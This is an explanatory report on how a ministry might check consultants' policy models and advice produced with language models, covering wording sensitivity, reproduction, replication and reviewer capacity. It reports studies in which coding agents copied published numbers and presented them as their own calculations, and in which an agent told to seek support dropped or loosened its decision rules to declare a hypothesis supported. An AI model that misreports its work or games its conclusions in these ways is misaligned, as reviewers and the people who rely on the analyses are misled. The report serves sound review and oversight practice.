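Some of this also applies to advice from language models. The inputs include the wording of the question, the documents supplied with it and the adviser's instructions to the model. None of these has a natural range like 0.5 to 0.7, so reviewers have to make up the variations. They also have to separate the effect of a change from the variation between runs with identical inputs.

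*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) uses a design that reviewers could borrow. It asks each model the same question ten times in the same words, then in 30 different wordings with the randomness turned down, and finally compares the average answers of different models. Suppose the ministry's reviewers did this with a language model that recommends a percentage cut. If the recommendations have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point across repeated runs and 4 points across wordings, the wording accounts for 16/17, or about 94 per cent, of the combined variance. Repeating the original question more times would tell the reviewers almost nothing about the effect of wording.

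Advice often looks fairly stable when the only test is to repeat the question. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) had a language model recommend a party to each of 6,022 survey respondents, twice. The two recommendations matched in 85 per cent of cases, and the totals for each party were nearly identical. The stable totals are reassuring for someone studying the model's bias towards a party, but less so for the roughly 900 people whose recommendation changed. Like each respondent, a ministry that asks for one recommendation depends on that single answer rather than on the totals.

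*AI Financial Advice* (2026) had a language model write advice as text and then translate the text into numbers. At the median, repeating only the translation produced a tenth as much variation in recommended spending as repeating the whole process, and a quarter as much in the recommended share of equities. Most of the variation arose in the writing, so a reviewer who keeps the consultancy's text and only rechecks the numbers extracted from it would miss most of it.

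*Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) changed only a household's answer to a question about its risk tolerance. The recommended share of stocks moved by 10.5 to 16.3 percentage points on average, depending on the model, while asking a model the same question twice moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. The pattern held across three rewordings of the prompt. A good adviser would also adjust the recommendation somewhat, but people's answers to such questions are not very reliable, and the models may give them too much weight.

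### Rewording the question

Advice should not change when an input changes but its meaning does not. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, tested this with 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal rights. They described each decision once by the chance of success and once by the chance of failure, such as "60 per cent will benefit" and "40 per cent will not", and asked seven language models to answer yes, no or uncertain.

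The answer changed in 32.4 per cent of cases. Direct switches between "yes" and "no" were rare, at 0.63 per cent, so a reviewer who looked only for these would have called the models consistent. Usually a model moved between "uncertain" and either "yes" or "no", most often from "uncertain" when the prompt mentioned success to "no" when it mentioned failure.

Random variation does not explain this. In a follow-up with three of the models, answers differed in 7.1 per cent of comparisons when the wording was the same and in 34.3 per cent when it was opposite. Zhang and colleagues then found that when the prompt gave both probabilities, the answer changed in only 6.7 per cent of cases, about the same as with ordinary repetition. Telling the models to look past the wording helped less, and the answer still changed in 22.8 per cent of cases. The ministry could likewise always state both the chance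 that the river recovers and the chance that it does not. Consistent advice can still be bad, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, and newer models than the ones they tested may do better.

Turning off a model's randomness does not stop its answers from varying. *Clash of Languages* (2026) measured the political slant of answers in several languages and found that about 87 per cent of the variance lay among answers by the same model, in the same language and on the same topic. The figure was almost the same whether the temperature, which controls randomness, was zero or 0.7. Most of this spread therefore comes from differences in wording, and the study could trace only a small part of it to anything specific.

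Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, reworded standard test questions and split the variance in correct answers into a part due to some questions being harder than others and a part due to rewording the same question. For a single test, the second part's share of the variance is exactly the total Sobol index of the wording. That share reached half for some models, but this is an upper limit because each prompt ran only once, so random variation counts as an effect of wording.

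Typing errors and odd spacing reduced accuracy more than polite paraphrases did. In the worst case of each kind, Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of 6.5 points of accuracy to errors within words and 0.4 to paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues used a language model to write the paraphrases, and they suggest that this may have made the questions easier. Reviewers who ask an AI system to reword the consultancy's prompt could therefore underestimate how much its wording affects the results. They should include some wordings by ministry staff, with the typing errors left in.

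The evidence is mixed. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) asked several models paraphrased questions about political disputes and found that changes of stance were relatively rare, although up to five models changed on a few topics. Advice seems to be most sensitive to wording on questions where the model has no firm position, which may also be where a ministry most wants help.

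The instructions given to an AI model can affect its policy recommendations more than the choice of model does. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) ran 6,000 simulated deliberations in which AI agents represented members of the public. When all the agents came from one model family, the instructions in their prompts affected policy outcomes more than the choice among five versions. Outcomes differed by only 1.28 percentage points between versions. A consultancy that reports the model but not the instructions therefore omits the more influential input.

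### Changing the documents

Many advisers use systems that search a collection for relevant documents and put them into the prompt. Even the order of the documents can affect the answer. *Stable-RAG* (2026) and *ReFilter* (2026) both tested small open models with the documents in their original order and then shuffled, and each proposes a way to make these systems less sensitive to order. *ReFilter* found that shuffling reduced accuracy noticeably more in standard systems than in its own. Reviewers can run the same test on any system that lets them supply the documents.

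Auditors can also remove documents to see which ones the recommendation depends on. With 40 documents, leaving out each in turn takes 40 runs, or 400 if each run is repeated ten times. Like other one-at-a-time analyses, this misses effects that appear only when several inputs change together. If two reports contain the same mistaken estimate of a river's flow, removing either one doesn't change the recommendation, because the other still contains the estimate. Testing all 780 pairs ten times each would take 7,800 runs. It would be quicker to group the documents by original source and remove one group at a time.

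### When the language model prepares the evidence

An adviser may use a language model only to sort texts, and then analyze the results with ordinary statistics. The consultancy might use a model to label thousands of letters from farmers as for or against the cut, and then report that smallholders object more than large farms. The choice of model and prompt can change such a finding too.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies, using 18 language models and several prompts. They used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses and compared the conclusions with those from human labels. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31 per cent of the time. The most common mistake was missing a real effect. The error rate approached 70 per cent for results close to the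 threshold of statistical significance.

Deliberate manipulation was much easier. By choosing among the models and a handful of paraphrased prompts, an analyst could produce a significant effect for 94.4 per cent of the hypotheses with no real effect. For 68.3 per cent of those with a real effect, the analyst could make it appear to go in the wrong direction, and in either case the final report would look the same as an honest one.

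Baumann and colleagues also found that the choice of prompt accounted for less than 1 per cent of the explained variation in the risk of error. No style of prompt was reliably safer across all the tasks, so careful wording offers little protection. A different wording can still reverse the result for a particular hypothesis. The ministry's reviewers should ask the consultancy for every model and prompt it tried, and have people label a sample of the letters. In the tests, 100 human labels alone protected better against false findings than 100,000 labels from a language model.

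Some choices have no correct answer to compare them with. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) describes a study by Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle of the Bennett School of Public Policy in Cambridge. They used four methods to look for the main themes in 63 United Nations documents about AI.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Close reading by five experts | Implicit relationships and assumptions that the AI models missed |
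| Chat with a customised version of GPT-4 | 713 labels with quotations, which the researchers grouped into 12 themes |
| Automatic script that sent each document to a GPT model | 473 labels with quotations and 57 overlapping themes, which the researchers reduced to nine |
| Statistical model of words that occur together | 14 rough topics, without quotations |

All four covered the same core areas, including human rights, security and international cooperation, so a minister who wanted only a general impression could have used any of them. The details depended on human decisions, even in the automatic method. Its script analysed each document separately, so somebody had to decide which of the 57 themes were the same. Turobov and Coyle set the criteria for this themselves and checked the remaining themes against the quotations. They conclude that whoever writes the criteria decides which themes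 exist, and that a better model would not change this.

They recommend that departments let the model do the first round of labelling and leave the themes to analysts. A written protocol should require a quotation for every label. If the consultancy followed such a protocol for the farmers' letters, the reviewers could regroup the labels by different criteria. They might find that a complaint about wells, previously grouped under "technical concerns", was the one most smallholders shared.

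## Reproducing the result and replicating it independently

Sensitivity analysis takes the consultancy's program as given. The ministry's reviewers also need to know whether the program produces the numbers in the report, and whether someone who did the work independently would reach the same conclusion.

Reproduction means getting the same result from the original data and code. Replication means testing the same conclusion with new data, new code or a different model. A robustness check tests whether the conclusion still holds after a reasonable change of method. These checks can be ordered by how much work they usually take.

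| Check | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the code | Missing files, and numbers that differ from the report | Mistakes that the program repeats every time |
| Read the code for errors | Slips such as duplicated records or a wrong column | Bad data, and defensible choices that decide the answer |
| Try other reasonable analyses | Conclusions that depend on one choice of method | Faults in the data that every analysis uses |
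| Rebuild the model from its description | Undocumented choices, and slips in the original program | Mistakes in the description itself |
| Use new data or a different model | Conclusions that hold for only one dataset or model | Mistakes that both versions share |

Rerunning the same code repeats any error in it. If the consultancy's program counts every farm on sandy soil twice, it will do the same on the reviewers' computer, and the projected shortage will match the report exactly. Only someone who reads the code or writes a new program is likely to notice the error.

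Passing one of these checks is also weak evidence that a paper will pass another. In *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), the Center for Open Science summarises SCORE, a programme in which 865 researchers applied several of the checks to social science papers from 2009 to 2018. The results were only weakly related across checks.

### Rerunning and reading the code

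Many reviews fail because the reviewers cannot get the data. SCORE researchers looked for the data behind 600 papers and found them for only 24 per cent. They then tried to reproduce 143 papers. They got precisely the published result 77 per cent of the time when they had both data and code, but only 11 per cent of the time when they had to reconstruct the dataset from public sources. Authors who share their files may also keep them in better order, so sharing probably does not explain the whole difference. Still, the ministry's reviewers should not accept a list of public data sources in place of the consultancy's own files.

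Reproduction succeeds more often at journals that require authors to share their data and code. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026), a project led by the Institute for Replication, examined 110 articles from such journals and found that more than 85 per cent of the published claims were reproducible. About a quarter of the studies nevertheless contained coding errors, not counting minor problems such as broken file paths. Some programs duplicated large numbers of observations, and others mislabelled the main treatment for many or all of the cases. Not every error affected a conclusion. Only about 30 per cent of the articles came with the raw data and the code that cleaned them, so the project's reviewers probably missed some errors.

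In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this work a small team can do in a day. They put 288 researchers into 103 teams and gave each team a published study with its data and code. The teams had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for coding errors, and propose and run two robustness checks. The researchers randomly assigned each team to work without AI, use ChatGPT as it liked, or let ChatGPT lead. People in the AI-led teams were not supposed to read the article, the data or the code themselves.

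| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the result | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes to reproduce it | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Teams that ran at least one good robustness check | 94% | 94% | 57% |

Human-only teams found more than twice as many major errors (those that could affect the claim under test) as AI-assisted teams, although both groups could read everything. The differences in the number of minor errors found were too small to rule out chance.

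The events took place in 2024, with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the figure of 37 per cent is a poor guide to what AI systems can do now. The human results have aged less, and they are not very reassuring. The reruns were easy because the organisers had already reproduced every selected result with only small fixes, but finding errors was hard. Some of the studies contained errors that the organisers knew about, and teams missed about 85 per cent of them on average. Human-only teams missed somewhat fewer, roughly 78 per cent after adjusting for differences between teams and events. Three trained researchers can therefore confirm in a morning that a program gives the published number and still miss most of its errors by the end of the day.

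Brodeur and colleagues cite an average cost of about $365 to reproduce a study from one of ten leading economics journals, and about $750 per article for the American Economic Association's data-editing work. A wrong water policy would cost farmers far more. But these sums mostly pay for rerunning well-organized code and data. In the Institute for Replication's project, teams also read the code and tried other analyses, and they worked an average of 13 days on each article. The consultancy's model is also much larger than a typical article's code, and the CovidSim audit took ten researchers and a supercomputer.

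### AI agents that rerun studies

AI systems have become far better at reproducing published results since 2024. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, tested two coding agents, which are AI systems that write code, run it and fix errors without help. They used 221 tasks from 54 papers, such as running the code and reporting one coefficient. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4 per cent of the tasks right, and Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1 per cent. Claude Code got every task for a paper right in 78.0 per cent of cases, and Codex did so in 35.8 per cent. Much of the gap came from getting the code to run. Claude Code repaired every missing package and broken path it met, while Codex produced no answer for 17.8 per cent of the tasks.

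Scores were much lower on an earlier test, CORE-Bench, where the best agent in 2024 got 19 per cent on the hardest tasks, according to Alizadeh and colleagues. Both of their own agents scored 100 per cent on CORE-Bench's social science papers. When they removed titles, authors' names and other identifying details, the scores fell to 88.9 and 76.5 per cent, so the agents may have been finding some answers instead of calculating them.

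The 93.4 per cent figure also depends on how the researchers chose the studies. They kept only results that came out the same in three manual runs, to measure the agents and not the quality of the papers. The consultancy's files will not have passed such a test. An agent may fail on them because a file is missing, and the reviewers need it to report this.

Alizadeh and colleagues tested this with ten tasks in which some necessary material was missing, so the correct answer was that nobody could reproduce the result. They ran each task three times. Claude Code and Codex always answered correctly when they had only the code and data. When the researchers added the published paper, Claude Code was right in 19 of 30 runs (63.3 per cent) and Codex in 27 (90 per cent). The agents tended to take the expected number from the paper and report it as if they had calculated it. Over all 221 tasks, the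 paper raised both agents' scores slightly, so a reviewer who looked only at the average would have thought that it helped.

Ten tasks are too few to give a precise rate, but other researchers have seen the same thing. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early versions of the system it describes, agents with access to the results often copied them.

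Pressure to agree with the paper can make this worse. When the agents were told to explore alternative approaches and pick the results closest to the published ones, Codex's score on the impossible tasks fell from 90 to 60 per cent. Alizadeh and colleagues also describe a fall for Claude Code, from 100 to 70 per cent, but the 100 comes from runs without the paper. Claude Code scored 63.3 per cent when it had the paper without this instruction, so it did no worse with the instruction.

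The ministry's reviewers can avoid most of this by giving an agent the code and data, keeping the consultancy's report away from it, and comparing the numbers themselves. They can also delete one data file from a copy of the package and see whether the agent reports it missing. If it returns a full set of results anyway, they should not trust its other reruns.

### Why honest analysts disagree

Even if the code contains no mistakes, another competent analyst might get a different result, because analysing data involves many decisions that have no standard answer.

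In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau and colleagues (2022) gave 161 researchers in 73 teams the same international survey data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. Every researcher who finished became a co-author whatever the result, so nobody had to find an effect to get published.

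The teams' estimates ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones. They submitted 1,261 different statistical models. Some teams measured immigration by the share of immigrants in the population and others by the yearly change in that share. They also chose different countries, survey years and ways of adjusting for the tendency of people in the same country to answer alike. One team concluded that nobody could test the hypothesis reliably with these data.

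Breznau and colleagues identified 166 such decisions, but these left more than 95 per cent of the variation in the estimates unexplained. Expertise and prior beliefs barely predicted what a team would find, so a ministry could not have avoided the problem by hiring the most qualified team. Some teams also had to change their results after the organisers could not reproduce them and found coding mistakes.

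This question was probably unusually hard, because small choices can easily change the sign of an effect close to zero. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) used a random sample of 20 of the teams. On average, 58.5 per cent of a team's estimates were compatible with no effect, 22.1 per cent were significantly negative and 19.4 per cent were significantly positive.

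SCORE's broader test, in which at least five analysts independently reanalysed the data behind each of 100 papers, had milder results. According to the Center for Open Science, 74 per cent of the reanalyses reached the original conclusion, 24 per cent found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2 per cent found the opposite. But only 34 per cent came close to the original effect size. This difference matters to the ministry because its consultancy recommends a specific number. Other analysts might well agree that farmers take too much water from the river but disagree about whether the cut should be a tenth, a fifth or a third.

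In the Institute for Replication's project, 72 per cent of statistically significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction when reviewers changed the analysis, but only 45 per cent did when they changed how the study measured its outcome. More experienced reviewers found the results less robust, which suggests that they knew better which changes to test. For the water model, a sensible first change would be to the definition of a shortage.

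Borjas and Breznau (2026) reported in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* that researchers' views on immigration policy had influenced their results, which would help explain why the 73 teams disagreed. For *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) reran that analysis and got the same numbers. They then found a coding error that had in effect excluded 80 data points, from four teams, that contradicted the hypothesis. Once they corrected it, the association was no longer statistically significant. Ideology may still have had some influence, but the rerun alone would have confirmed a result that depended on a coding error.

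### The same estimates, a different verdict

Alizadeh and colleagues compared the 20 human teams to newer versions of the two coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5. Each agent worked through the immigration question 20 times, from research plan to written conclusion, with no memory of earlier runs.

Analyses differed across 20 runs of the same agent. Claude Code produced 1,058 estimates and Codex 359, compared with 342 from the human teams. The agents' estimates were mostly similar to the human ones, and most were compatible with no effect.

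The researchers then repeated the experiment with an added instruction to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

| | Neutral instructions | Told to seek support |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: significantly negative estimates | 18.7% | 26.0% |
| Claude Code: runs that declared the hypothesis supported | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
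| Codex: significantly negative estimates | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Codex: runs that declared the hypothesis supported | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The share of Claude Code's verdicts that supported the hypothesis rose from 10 per cent under neutral instructions to 90 per cent when it was told to seek support, while its estimates hardly changed. It mostly shifted its verdicts by not committing to a rule for what would count as support. Under neutral instructions, it set such a rule in advance in 11 of its 20 plans, for example that at least four of six estimates had to be negative and significant. When told to seek support, it included one in only eight plans and quoted one in only two conclusions. It declared the hypothesis supported in at least ten of the 12 runs without a rule. In three other runs, it kept a rule but loosened it or stretched the threshold.

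Merely telling the agents that they believed immigration reduced support had much less effect. Claude Code's supportive verdicts rose from two to five out of 20 and Codex's from three to four, which could easily be chance. Nobody told the human teams to seek support, so the experiment does not show that people would have resisted that instruction.

Reviewers can guard against this with little effort. The ministry should write down its decision rule before it sees any results, and the reviewers should apply it to the full set of estimates, not to the consultancy's summary. With the projection for each year, they can apply the one-year-in-ten rule in a few minutes. They should also ask for the instructions the consultancy gave its agents, because agents told to "check that the cut is justified" may reach the opposite conclusion from agents told to "report what the model gives", even with the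 same numbers.

### Rebuilding the model from its description

Someone who writes a new program without seeing the old one is unlikely to repeat its mistakes. Reviewers can therefore learn more from getting the same result with a new program than from getting it by rerunning the original code, but until recently writing a new program took far more work.

Kohler and colleagues automated the reanalysis of 48 papers that people had already verified as reproducible. A language model extracted the description of the methods from each paper and blanked out the numbers in its tables. An agent then received the description, the empty tables and the original data, and wrote new code to fill in the tables. It could not see the paper, the original code or the results. An ordinary program compared the new tables with the original ones cell by cell.

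The agents got the sign of a coefficient right 75 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on the system. Always guessing "positive" would have scored 68 per cent, so the weakest system was not much better. For the best system, more than 80 per cent of the coefficients fell within 1.96 standard errors of the original, the usual margin for a 95 per cent confidence interval. These figures exclude the coefficients that an agent failed to produce, about a fifth on average.

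Many failures came from the papers. One paper's data used a number for each political party, but the paper did not specify which number meant the Democrats. One agent guessed 100, and another correctly guessed 200. Kohler and colleagues trace the largest share of discrepancies to this kind of gap or mismatch between the paper and its code. But they used a language model to assign the causes, and human checkers confirmed only 33 of the 49 they examined.

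Alizadeh and colleagues found something similar when they asked two agents to recover 72 published coefficients from an earlier study of immigration and social policy. With the original code, both agents matched essentially all of them. With only a description of the methods, they agreed with the study on sign and significance 69 and 78 per cent of the time, but reproduced the exact figures in about 1 per cent of cases or fewer. One survey recorded a refusal to state household income as 999,996, and neither the paper nor its supplement explained how the study had treated these values, so the agents had to decide how to handle them.

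If the ministry's reviewers cannot rebuild the water model from its documentation, the documentation is incomplete, but the recommendation is not necessarily wrong. They should ask the consultancy about the missing choices and try again. A spreadsheet that calculates the water balance of two or three districts from the written description would test whether the program matches its documentation, so the reviewers do not have to rebuild the whole model.

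One rebuild by an AI agent is not enough because its results can vary between runs. When Kohler and colleagues ran two of their systems three times on the same papers, results differed by more than 1.96 of the original standard errors in 25 to 32 per cent of the comparisons between runs. Results can also change when people rewrite the code. Reviewers in the Institute for Replication's project recoded 23 analyses in different software and found major differences in three and minor differences in ten.

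### Testing the conclusion on new data

A result can pass all the checks so far even if the data are wrong or unusual. To find out whether they are, somebody has to collect or locate new data.

About half of published findings in the social sciences fail to replicate. According to the Center for Open Science, SCORE researchers repeated 164 studies with new data, and 49 per cent gave a statistically significant result in the original direction. The effects were much smaller, with an average correlation of 0.10 compared with 0.25 in the originals.

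The success rate of replications depends heavily on what counts as success. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports rates from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent across thirteen ways of judging a replication. If the ministry commissions a replication, it should choose the criterion before anyone sees the data, or the consultancy and its critics will each choose their own afterwards.

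A failed replication does not prove that the original study was badly done. SCORE repeated only positive findings, and a study is more likely to report a positive finding when chance has made the effect look large, so some shrinkage is normal when others measure the effect again. The effect may also be real in one place and absent in another, which matters a great deal to a ministry that uses estimates from a different river.

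In the Institute for Replication's project, 87 per cent of significant estimates stayed significant when reviewers brought in new data, a much higher figure. But this is a share of estimates, not of studies. The new data could also be a more recent wave of the same survey, and a finding should stay significant more often when the new data closely resemble the old.

AI agents have not removed the main obstacle, which is getting the data. Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues (2026) built *ReplicatorBench* from 19 claims that people had already tried to replicate, unsuccessfully in five cases. Given each claim and the paper it came from, the agents had to extract details such as the original data and methods, search the web for new data, plan and run the analysis, and interpret the result. They designed and ran analyses well but struggled to find suitable data.

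The ministry faces the same difficulty, because data on the effect of cutting allowances exist only where somebody has cut them. If a neighbouring basin cut its allowances ten years ago, the reviewers could give the consultancy the conditions there before the cut and ask it to predict what followed, using its model. The consultancy should commit to a prediction before it learns the outcome, because otherwise it could adjust the model until the prediction matches.

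### How much independent checks add

A ministry that worries about errors can ask several people to check. Suppose each of three checkers misses an error 30 per cent of the time. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss it is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027,

or 2.7 per cent. If they share a blind spot and always miss the same errors, the chance is 30 per cent, and the ministry has paid three times for one check.

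Most real cases lie somewhere between the two. Suppose a fifth of all errors are of a kind that none of the checkers would ever notice, and each checker misses one in eight of the rest, independently. Each still misses 30 per cent overall, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. The chance that all three miss an error is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ = 0.202.

A fourth checker of the same kind would reduce this only from 20.2 to 20.0 per cent. A fourth who also misses 30 per cent of errors, but independently of the others, would reduce it to 6.0 per cent. So the ministry should usually look for a different kind of checker before paying for another of the same kind.

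Independence also helps less when each checker misses most errors. If each misses 85 per cent, the average for known errors in the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, then 61 per cent of errors would get past all three of three independent checkers, and it would take 19 checkers to bring that below 5 per cent. Some errors are harder to see than others, so even 19 would probably miss more than this calculation implies.

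Reviewers can measure the overlap by planting errors in a copy of the code. If two independent checkers each miss 30 of 100 planted errors, they should have about nine misses in common. The checkers in the example with the shared blind spot would have about 21 in common. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and whoever plants them may have blind spots too.

People who check a result using the same data can all miss the same error. All 73 teams in the experiment by Breznau and colleagues used the same surveys, so they could have agreed perfectly and still missed a badly translated question. Likewise, if a faulty gauge reads 10 per cent low, everyone who relies on it will underestimate how much water the river has.

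Models built separately can also share code. Two consultancies, for example, may use the same free software to calculate evaporation. An error in that software would affect both models, and neither consultancy would find it by comparing results with the other.

A shared language model is harder to detect, because two AI products with different names can run on the same one. When Kohler and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 inside three different agent programs, it got 75 to 91 per cent of signs right, depending on the program. The surrounding software therefore matters, but a misconception that GPT-5.4 learned in training could appear in all three.

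Products from different companies are not fully independent either. Alizadeh and colleagues found that the analytic choices of their two agents, Claude Code and Codex, overlapped more with each other than with those of human teams, and more than the human teams' choices overlapped with one another. They measured overlap with the Jaccard similarity, which is the share of all the choices in two analyses that appear in both. A typical pair of one Claude Code analysis and one Codex analysis scored 0.55, while a typical pair of human analyses scored about 0.45. Pairs of an agent and a human scored 0.38 for Claude Code and 0.45 for Codex.

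Similar methods do not necessarily lead to similar mistakes, and this experiment did not directly measure shared mistakes. The one warning sign was that, when combining several survey questions into one scale, both agents produced estimates that differed from the human ones in the same direction. A ministry that has one AI agent check another's analysis should therefore give that check somewhat less weight than an independent second opinion.

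### Comparing several policy models

Ministries sometimes ask several modelling teams the same question and are reassured if the answers agree. Comparing the answers can reveal a structural error, such as CovidSim's lack of care homes, if at least one other team has modelled the missing part. Agreement should reassure the ministry less when the models are closely related.

Suppose the ministry commissions n models. Each one's projection of the shortage has an error with standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. The error of their average then has a variance of

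σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

If σ is 10 percentage points, the average of five independent models has a standard error of 4.5 points. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 7.7 points, about what the ministry would get from 1.7 independent models. A hundred models with the same correlation would only lower it to 7.1 points, because averaging does not reduce the error they share.

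The spread of the results can also mislead, because related models tend to give similar answers whether or not they are right. If the error in each of the five projections has a standard deviation (σ) of 10 points, and the errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.9, the expected variance among the projections is σ² × (1 − ρ), which gives a standard deviation of only 3.2 points. A minister who sees five projections between 18 and 24 per cent may mistake that range for the uncertainty, when it mainly reflects how much the models have in common.

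This is a practical worry for the many global water models whose irrigation estimates depend mostly on the irrigated area, as Puy and colleagues found. If five such models used the same map of irrigated land, their estimates would largely reflect that map and so would not be independent.

Reviewers can't determine ρ from the models' documentation, but they can ask each team for a list of its data sources, equations, borrowed code and language models, and look for overlaps. They can then give two models different maps of irrigated land, or swap the maps between them, and see how much the projections change. They could also run all the models on a past drought and check whether the errors occur in the same districts.

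Disagreement between models is easier to interpret than agreement, since two models that give different answers to the same question cannot both be right. If one projects a shortage of 5 per cent and another 25 per cent, the reviewers should find out which difference in data or equations produces the gap before averaging the results, because the average of 15 per cent might describe river conditions that neither team considers realistic.

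A hydrologist who has not seen any of the projections could provide the extra opinion instead of a large model, estimating the shortage in a few days from gauge records and canal capacities. The error of that estimate might be 15 points, compared with 10 for each of the five models. But if the five models' errors have a correlation of 0.9, their average still has a standard error of 9.6 points. Combining that average with the hydrologist's independent estimate, with each weighted in inverse proportion to its variance, would reduce the error to 8.1 points. Adding a sixth model like the others instead would leave it at 9.6.

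## Why human review runs out of time and misses errors

All of these checks take reviewers' time, and the water ministry has paid for little of it. Three people working 35 hours a week for three weeks have 315 hours in total. If tracing the source of one input value takes 20 minutes, they can trace 945 values. That would just cover a model the size of CovidSim, which has 940 inputs, and leave less than two hours to check the code, the decision rule and everything else.

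### A simple capacity model

A ministry that receives advice every month can estimate its shortfall from four numbers. Let n be the number of recommendations per month, k the number of checkable claims behind each one, m the minutes that one check takes, and H the hours that reviewers have per month. The share of claims that nobody checks is then

u = 1 − 60H / (n × k × m),

or zero if the reviewers have enough time for everything.

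*Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (Edwards, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) covers 110 reports on care homes, foster care and child protection. The reports averaged between two and seven recommendations each, depending on the source. Suppose a ministry gets ten reports a month with four recommendations each, every recommendation depends on 30 claims, and each claim takes 20 minutes to check. Checking everything would take 400 hours a month, but the reviewers have 300.

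| Situation | Hours needed per month | Share unchecked | Backlog after a year if reviewers skip nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 400 | 25% | 1,200 hours |
| Unfamiliar subjects, 30 minutes per check | 600 | 50% | 3,600 hours |
| Twice as many reports | 800 | 62.5% | 6,000 hours |
| Twice as many reports, 10 minutes per check | 400 | 25% | 1,200 hours |

The ministry can let the queue grow or leave claims unchecked. It can also tell its reviewers to work faster, but they will then miss more errors, which the table does not show. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito 2026) cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

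An average checking time can also hide the claim that matters most. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, point out that a brief AI answer may contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long summary of familiar material may be easy to assess. Suppose 29 of the 30 claims take ten minutes each to check, but the claim about whether farmers will drill wells takes three working days. A reviewer with a quota will check the 29 and report 97 per cent coverage, leaving the claim about wells unchecked.

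AI makes reports easier to write, so n will probably rise. Naito cites a study of more than two million preprints in which researchers who adopted language models increased their output by 24 to 89 per cent, depending on field and background. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a few weeks of automated research that produced material for 45 papers and eight experimental programmes. At an assumed three working days per item, one person would need about 160 working days to check it all. According to the paper, three days is too short for a careful check, so the real figure is probably higher.

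### Verification debt, capped loads and "verification-first" review

Celik and Al-Hashimi use the term "verification debt" for checking that people have put off. The debt begins when somebody relies on an unchecked idea for a later claim or decision, even if the idea turns out to be correct. Until then, the idea is harmless as long as everyone treats it as provisional. For example, if a language model suggests an irrigation efficiency of 0.6, the consultancy can try the number out with little risk. Once the projected shortage, the cut in allowances and next year's budget depend on that number, correcting it means redoing all three.

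Celik and Al-Hashimi propose keeping a map that records each claim's origin, its status and the claims it depends on, and setting decision gates. Before work passes a gate, somebody must check the claims that the next step needs, or a named person must explicitly accept that some remain unchecked. The gates put the checking just before the consequential step, and the map shows what to redo if a claim turns out to be false. But somebody has to maintain the map. AI agents could draft it, but they want human experts to validate it, which takes more of the experts' scarce time. Their paper is a commentary and does not test whether the map saves more time than it takes.

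Naito would limit how much material reaches the reviewers. If V is the number of submissions and L the time each one needs, reviewers can do their job only while V × L is no greater than their capacity, C. Suppose the load grows at a compound rate g, capacity grows by a fixed amount each year (a fraction a of its starting level), and capacity is at first s times the load. The load overtakes capacity at the time t that solves

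(1 + g)ᵗ = s × (1 + at).

The left side always exceeds the right eventually. With growth of 30 per cent a year and no further hiring, doubling the staff once delays that point by only 2.6 years. Naito therefore prefers measures that slow the growth. The proposed system would score each submission by features that a clerk can count, such as pages, claims and references, and cap the total score admitted for review. Submissions above the cap would wait. Nobody would judge their content at this stage, because that would take up the time the cap is meant to save.

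Under the formula, adding staff sometimes gains more time than slowing growth. A ministry that starts with 50 per cent more capacity than it needs would run out after 1.5 years. Doubling the staff would extend this to 4.2 years, while halving the growth rate would extend it to only 2.9. Halving the growth rate gains more time only if capacity starts at more than 2.2 times the load. In Naito's simulations, which use assumed values, the cap gained a median of three years over hiring and training alone, but this advantage disappeared in most of them if the cap's effect faded within about six years.

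Naito designed the cap for places where anyone can submit, such as patent offices. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the November total, and trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. A public consultation on water policy could see a similar surge. But the ministry commissions its consultants' reports, so it can order fewer of them without any scoring system.

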